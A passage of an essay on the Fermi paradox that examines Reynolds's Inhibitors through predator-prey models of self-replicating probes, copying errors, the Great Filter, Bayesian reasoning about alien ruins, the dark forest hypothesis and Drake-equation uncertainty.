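Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* makes a separate argument, that mutant probes never catch up with the front of the original expansion. The original probes move outwards at top speed in all directions, and a mutant appears somewhere behind the leading edge. Its descendants are no faster and must also stop to copy themselves. This doesn't apply to the Inhibitors, who were in place long before their victims set out.

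Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought that Forgan's predators were too much like foxes. A mutated probe that has learned to eat other probes should still be able to mine an asteroid. With x for the original probes and y for the predators, they wrote:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay represents growth from raw materials, and Bx represents original probes mutating into predators. By assumption, α is larger than B and A is larger than γ, so each kind can grow without eating the other.

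Under these assumptions the predators and the original probes cannot coexist. The number of predators always rises, because mining alone more than covers their losses. Once y passes (α − B)/β, the original probes lose more than they gain, and they never recover because the number of predators never falls. The originals die out and the predators fill the galaxy at a similar pace. The cycles return if A is zero, when the predators can eat only probes. Neither model empties the galaxy of machines, and Chen and colleagues' result makes the problem worse, since the total number of probes hardly falls.

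These predators eat probes, whereas the Inhibitors destroy civilisations. A berserker doesn't need victims to reproduce, so killing them all does not starve it. It resembles Chen and colleagues' predators in this respect, and the natural recovery in Forgan's model would not protect its victims. New civilisations would still appear, because they evolve from other life on their planets whether or not earlier ones survive. A model of the Inhibitors would need a term for this steady supply, and neither paper has one.

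The models apply more directly to the Greenfly, the runaway terraforming machines that the Inhibitors held back in Reynolds's later books, because in that case one kind of self-replicating machine does destroy another. Forgan's results suggest that the Inhibitors could have kept the Greenfly's numbers down for a very long time without eliminating them. The models also suggest that a mutant that ate Inhibitors and ignored civilisations could replace them, leaving the galaxy full of machines but unguarded.

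### Copying errors

The machines might wear out before they got far. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares a probe with a living cell, whose protein-making machinery makes the parts for its own successors. If the machinery is accurate enough, errors settle at a tolerable level. Below a critical accuracy, faulty machinery makes worse machinery until the process collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

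In Kowald's illustrative model, a probe of generation n has a quality of q^n. With q = 0.95, each generation is 5 per cent worse than the last. Copying takes 500 years at first, slows as quality falls, and stops when quality drops below 10 per cent, after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart, the probes can get no further than 225 light years. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000.

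The result is in a sense built into the model, because any q below 1 eventually leads to collapse. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to go on for ever, but argues that they wouldn't want to. Extra precision makes a probe larger and slower to copy, and its builders would not live to see results from stars thousands of light years away.

The usual reply is that a probe can correct errors by carrying several copies of its plans, comparing them and repairing any that differ. This alone doesn't answer Kowald, because the errors Kowald describes occur in the hardware while the software stays intact. The probe would also have to check its tools against something outside itself, such as the wavelength of light from a particular element, which is the same at every star. It could then detect and replace a badly made tool before it spoiled the next generation. *Slingshot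 Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) makes the broader point that such machines, unlike living things, would be carefully designed.

Crossing 100,000 light years in steps of five light years takes 20,000 generations. For quality to stay above Kowald's 10 per cent, each generation could lose only about 0.01 per cent, roughly 400 times less than in his example. That is a severe requirement for an explorer whose builders want quick results, but the builders of a permanent guard have a much stronger reason to meet it. Kowald's argument from motive is therefore weaker against the Inhibitors than against Tipler's probes. Long dormancy would also help the Inhibitors, because a dormant machine makes no copies.

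### What astronomers might find

If the machines had passed through the Solar System, they might have left something behind. Kowald thought the asteroid belt was a likely place because it has plenty of material and weak gravity. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited the belt's two largest objects, Vesta and Ceres, and found no probe. The bright spots on Ceres briefly looked interesting but appear to be natural.

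Ellery expects old asteroid mines to be hard to tell from natural damage and considers the Moon a better place to look. A probe could have built nuclear reactors there from local materials, and these would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. He also suggests that a visitor might have buried a gift in exchange for what it took, where only a technologically capable species could find it. In *Revelation Space*, an alien artifact may instead be a device the Inhibitors left to detect intelligent species.

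Further away, astronomers could look for large-scale engineering. Universe Today objects that machines taking apart planets or stars within thousands of light years should produce obvious flashes of energy or make whole stars disappear. This is a good objection if the machines are constantly at work. But if the Inhibitors had attacked 1,000 species in a billion years, attacks would average one per million years across the galaxy. The chance of light from one reaching us in a given century would be about one in 10,000.

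Moving stars might be just as hard to notice. The Inhibitors want to rearrange the galaxy before it meets Andromeda, and Ćirković includes engines for moving stars among the projects worth searching for. But shifting a star by 1,000 light years over 3 billion years would mean changing its speed by only about 100 metres per second on average. Neighbouring stars already move relative to one another at tens of kilometres per second. Astronomers would be much more likely to spot the engine than the change in the star's path.

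Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that advanced expansion would be quiet in any case. He envisions artificial intelligence running small factories and probes, without an empire or huge structures around stars. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which would be a trivial amount for a civilisation with industry in space.

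Quiet expansion should still leave weak traces, such as a small probe or signs of minor mining. Ivliev therefore treats the absence of any artefact as evidence that no old civilisation with this technology arose within reach of us. But people have examined very little of the Solar System closely enough to establish that absence. A thorough search that found nothing would be strong evidence against Ivliev's quiet probes, and against a Watcher like Benford's in every system. It would be much weaker evidence against the lures in *Revelation Space*, because the Inhibitors placed them beside curiosities such as Hades and had no need to leave one around an ordinary star like the Sun.

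## The Inhibitors as a Great Filter

Humans may never search the Solar System well enough to rule out machines like the Inhibitors, but the silence of the rest of the universe is also evidence. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the universe. They are the right star system, a molecule that can reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humans have reached, and a "colonization explosion".

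The chance that a given star produces such an explosion is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. There are about a billion trillion stars whose explosions could have reached us by now, and none has. The product must be tiny, so at least one step is much harder than it looks. Hanson estimated eleven hard steps, because he thought some items on the list contained more than one. If each has on average a one in 100 chance, the product is 1 in 10²², which is small enough to explain why no explosion has reached us.

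The easier it was for life to reach our stage, the more reason we have to worry about our future. If the origin of life is nearly impossible, humans have already been lucky and may face no major obstacle ahead. If everything up to our stage is easy, something stops almost every species soon afterwards, and we have no good reason to think that humans will be an exception.

We can't directly infer from the history of life on Earth how hard the past steps were. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to open five locks by trial and error, where the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. This person will nearly always fail, but in the rare cases where all five locks open in time, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about a quarter of an hour. We are like someone who opened all the locks. Complex cells took nearly 2 billion years to evolve from simple ones, which suggests a hard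 step, but we can't tell from the delay whether it was hard or extremely hard.

Hanson thought most of the filter was probably in biology. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as two of the places to look for it.

### Where the Inhibitors fit

In his podcast episode *Voices of the Future*, the science writer Matthew S. Williams puts the Inhibitors between Hanson's last two steps. Humans are at step eight, with an industrial civilisation on one planet, and deadly probes attack species as they move to step nine. In the novels, the attack comes a little later, once a species is already travelling between stars. Ivliev places the decisive filter earlier, before a civilisation has artificial intelligence that can run industry in space by itself.

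The Inhibitors are an unusual filter because they act late. Hanson argued that a devastating war would probably have to happen before a species had spread across its solar system, because afterwards somebody would survive. The Inhibitors can act later than that because they are machines that can follow the survivors.

The Inhibitors also don't fit the Great Filter's chain of probabilities very well. In the usual version, each star has an independent and equal chance of passing every step. With the Inhibitors, the first species to attempt the last step could pass it, but it then became almost impossible for later species. More habitable planets would normally make the silence harder to explain, but here they mostly mean more species for the Inhibitors to destroy, as long as the machines are reliable enough.

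This means that one civilisation did get through, the one that became the Inhibitors. Hanson could imagine probes that hunt other life, but he found it hard to see why they wouldn't also colonise the systems they visited, if colonising took little effort. Colonising would give them more probes and deny resources to their rivals. The galaxy then wouldn't look empty, because we would see the probes.

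Reynolds's answer is that the Inhibitors want to keep the galaxy fit for life, and using it up would defeat that purpose. This explains why the first machine would show restraint, but Hanson's worry is about competition over long periods, in this case a billion years. If a copying error produced a slightly greedier Inhibitor, its descendants would tend to outnumber the others. To stay hidden, the machines have to pass on their restraint as accurately as their hardware, or destroy any copy that loses it.

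The Inhibitors also act deliberately, in response to what a species does, whereas an asteroid strikes regardless of whether anybody has built a starship. A species that knew about the Inhibitors could stay at home, hide or fight, so its chances of survival would depend partly on its own choices.

But earlier species could have thought of these plans too. If many of them fought and even a few won, the winners should have spread across the galaxy by now. The silence is therefore evidence that fighting fails, but not that hiding fails, since hidden species would be silent too. Reynolds's humans do beat the Inhibitors, but with borrowed weapons and against an enemy that is wearing out.

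### What ruins would tell us

In *Where Are They?* (2008), Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life had started independently on two planets around one star, it would probably be common in the galaxy, and the origin of life could not be the hard step. More of the filter would then have to lie ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse than fossils of bacteria, because they would rule out more of the past steps as the hard one. Bostrom thought that finding something like a fossil vertebrate would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

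The ruins in *Revelation Space* are worse still, because they show that other species built cities, and in some cases spacecraft, and then died out. By Bostrom's reasoning, the first few ruins should have frightened the humans in the novels, before anyone knew about the Inhibitors.

It is possible to put rough numbers on this, although the numbers here are invented. Suppose that people start at 99 to 1 in favour of life being rare, over the hypothesis that machines cull species when they begin to travel between stars. Suppose also that the chance of finding ruins nearby is 0.0001 if life is rare and 0.1 if machines have been culling species for a billion years. Then somebody finds ruins. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of ruins gives:

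Culling: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Rare life: 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099

The probability of culling is now 0.001 divided by the sum of the two, or about 91 per cent, up from 1 per cent. An equally thorough search that found nothing would have had much less effect, lowering the probability only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

The calculation depends on how tidy the killers are. The Inhibitors leave ruins behind, but Saberhagen's berserkers would leave archaeologists much less to find.

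A bigger problem is that the calculation leaves out the most obvious suspect. Ruins are about as likely if species destroy themselves as if machines destroy them. Humans have already built nuclear weapons, whereas nobody has ever seen a berserker, so it seems reasonable to start with self-destruction as ten times more likely than culling:

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of ruins | Probability after finding ruins |
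|---|---|---|---|
| Rare life | 99 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Self-destruction | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Culling by machines | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

The probability of culling falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent only because we considered another explanation. The news is still bad, because the chance that some filter lies ahead is 99 per cent, but we can't tell from the ruins which of the two filters it is.

Statistical models of the silence also don't help much to distinguish self-destruction from culling. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) treats every combination of eight quantities as a possible universe and picks out those where the chance of contact is at most 5 per cent. Advanced civilisations tend to be short-lived in these universes, as we would expect from either explanation.

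Evidence of how extinct species died would help distinguish self-destruction from culling by the Inhibitors. Self-destruction should vary in timing and cause. Some species would die in nuclear wars soon after inventing the weapons, and others much later from something else. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) also proposes depopulation, which would leave cities intact but empty. Culling should kill species at roughly the same stage, just after their first starships, and often by the same method. One species killed by a stellar flare might be bad luck, but five species killed by flares, each shortly after it learned to cross space, would be very hard to explain as chance.

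The most telling discovery would be a species that had settled several star systems and died in all of them at about the same time. If the chance of finding this is 0.5 when machines are responsible and 0.01 when the species killed itself, the discovery would favour culling by 50 to 1. That would turn prior odds of 10 to 1 against culling into 5 to 1 in favour. Finding one of the machines would settle the matter more quickly, though in the novels people die from doing so.

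Like Hart, Bostrom insists that an explanation of this kind has to cover virtually every advanced civilisation. He therefore rejects asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, because some species would be lucky enough to escape them. He suggests that the most likely filter ahead may be a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and that destroys nearly all of them.

### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the galaxy is quiet because its civilisations fear one another. A civilisation that detects another cannot know whether it is friendly or will stay weak, so the safest course is to destroy it at once. The survivors keep silent, like hunters in a dark forest. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) presents this and the berserker hypothesis as two responses to the same danger. A frightened civilisation can hide from possible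 enemies or send probes to destroy them first.

The Inhibitors need one builder and machines that keep working for a billion years, while a dark forest needs many living civilisations, each able to kill at a distance and frightened enough to do it. Hart's objection that some civilisation would behave differently has less force than usual against the dark forest, because any that did would be destroyed. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011, written in 2005), Adrian Kent similarly suggested that evolutionary selection on a cosmic scale might extinguish species that advertise themselves, leaving only the discreet ones.

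The two explanations also predict different ruins. In a dark forest, the nearest frightened neighbour destroys a species after learning where it lives, even if that species has never left home, and uses whatever weapon it has, whereas the Inhibitors kill species that have learned to travel. A dark forest should also contain many living civilisations, all hiding. It struggles to explain how a species that spreads quickly to a thousand systems before anyone notices would be destroyed, because attacking one system would only warn the rest.

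Fear of other civilisations is a better reason to hide than to attack. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports the game-theory argument that an advanced civilisation does best to remain undetected, since a more capable one might destroy it. An attack may reveal the attacker. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Harvey Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume everyone involved is already known.

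Dam works through a case that ought to favour striking. Your neighbour will attack you every turn, with a 99 per cent chance of killing you. Your own strike has a 90 per cent chance of killing the neighbour, and you have a 90 per cent chance of surviving other hazards each turn. Over three turns, you will be alive at the start of 2.63 turns on average if you strike and 1.91 if you do nothing. But a third party you haven't noticed might punish you for striking, or help you if you don't. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if you put the chance of any such party acting at 44.5 per cent or less. If you are planning for 200 further turns, the limit is 3.9 per cent.

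Above the limit, striking might still be right, depending on what you think the third party would do. The result doesn't refute the dark forest argument, but it complicates it, because if there are many hunters, you should expect one of them to witness the strike. This matters less for the Inhibitors, since for most of their history nobody could punish them.

Reynolds's galaxy has some of both, because its hidden species kill neighbours who might attract the Inhibitors. Williams notes that the Conjoiners' name for the machines, wolves, suggests hunters lurking in a dark forest, and wonders whether Liu took some inspiration from it. *Revelation Space* came out eight years before Liu's novel, so this is possible, but Williams offers no evidence for it.

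Liu had plenty of other possible sources. *Where to Search For Life* (2026), an apparently tongue-in-cheek paper on science fiction as a guide to finding aliens, traces the comparison back to Murray Leinster in 1945 and also credits Greg Bear. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) finds the same reasoning in *The Killing Star*, a 1995 novel by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski. Liu may also have thought of it on his own.

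### Doing without a filter ahead

Perhaps nothing is killing off civilisations. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence seems strange only because people are overconfident about how common life should be. The usual estimate comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of planets with life and the time for which a civilisation stays detectable. People put in a best guess for each factor and get a galaxy with many civilisations.

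"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show the problem with multiplying best guesses. Nine factors are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, several sometimes come out low together, and the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

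With realistic uncertainties, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52 per cent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. Adding the observation that nobody has settled our region raises these chances to as much as 99.6 and 85 per cent. It also lowers the typical estimate of how often life begins by a factor of up to 10³⁷, but lowers the typical estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by a factor of two at most. The observation is therefore mostly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that anything will kill us.

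There may therefore be no paradox for the Inhibitors to explain. However, this argument depends on enormous uncertainty about how life begins, and finding fossils on Mars, a possibility Bostrom discusses, would remove much of that uncertainty.

Max Baak and Hella Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reply that this leaves out the important observation that humans exist. They rule out any estimate so low that even one civilisation in the observable universe would be a surprise. In their calculation, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 26 per cent to 2.4 per cent. For our own galaxy it falls only from 48 to 32 per cent, so the reply does little to restore the local puzzle that the Inhibitors answer. They count us as "alone" when the expected number of civilisations is below one. At an expected number of exactly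 one, the chance that anybody else exists is 42 per cent.

The dispute is about whether our own existence is evidence. Bostrom says it isn't evidence of how common intelligence is, because every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Baak and Snoek say we should ask how likely our existence was before it happened. Another school favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, a rule called the self-indication assumption. Kipping points out that this rule leads us to expect a crowded universe, so something must suppress observers to explain the silence. Spreading machines would be enough, though he cautions that other things would be too.

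If 1,000 times as many species reach our stage under culling as under rare life, the rule turns the earlier odds of 99 to 1 against culling into a 91 per cent probability in its favour. That seems like a lot to learn without finding a single ruin, and philosophers still disagree about whether to accept the rule.

Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, offer another explanation for the silence that needs no killers. If evolution needs several hard steps, advanced life should mostly appear much later than now, on planets that last far longer than the Earth, which makes humans look strangely early. They propose that "loud" civilisations are filling the universe, so life on an untouched planet has to evolve early, before they take the room. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent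 of the universe and will meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years. We can't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so they arrive soon after their light does.

Berezin (2018) describes a grimmer version in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, in which the first species to expand destroys all the others without noticing. Since nobody has destroyed us, that species may well be ours, a future Berezin considers "even worse than extinction".

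The model of loud aliens relies on the hard-steps model and shares its weaknesses. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes an alternative in which something like humans was a fairly predictable outcome. The paper does not claim to have refuted the older model. If the alternative is right, the early arrival of humans needs no special explanation, and biology can account for less of the silence, leaving more to be explained by a filter ahead.

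Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming loud is below about 1 in 10,000. A galaxy with as many dead species as Reynolds's would imply a still lower chance, including for humans, who are currently a quiet civilisation.
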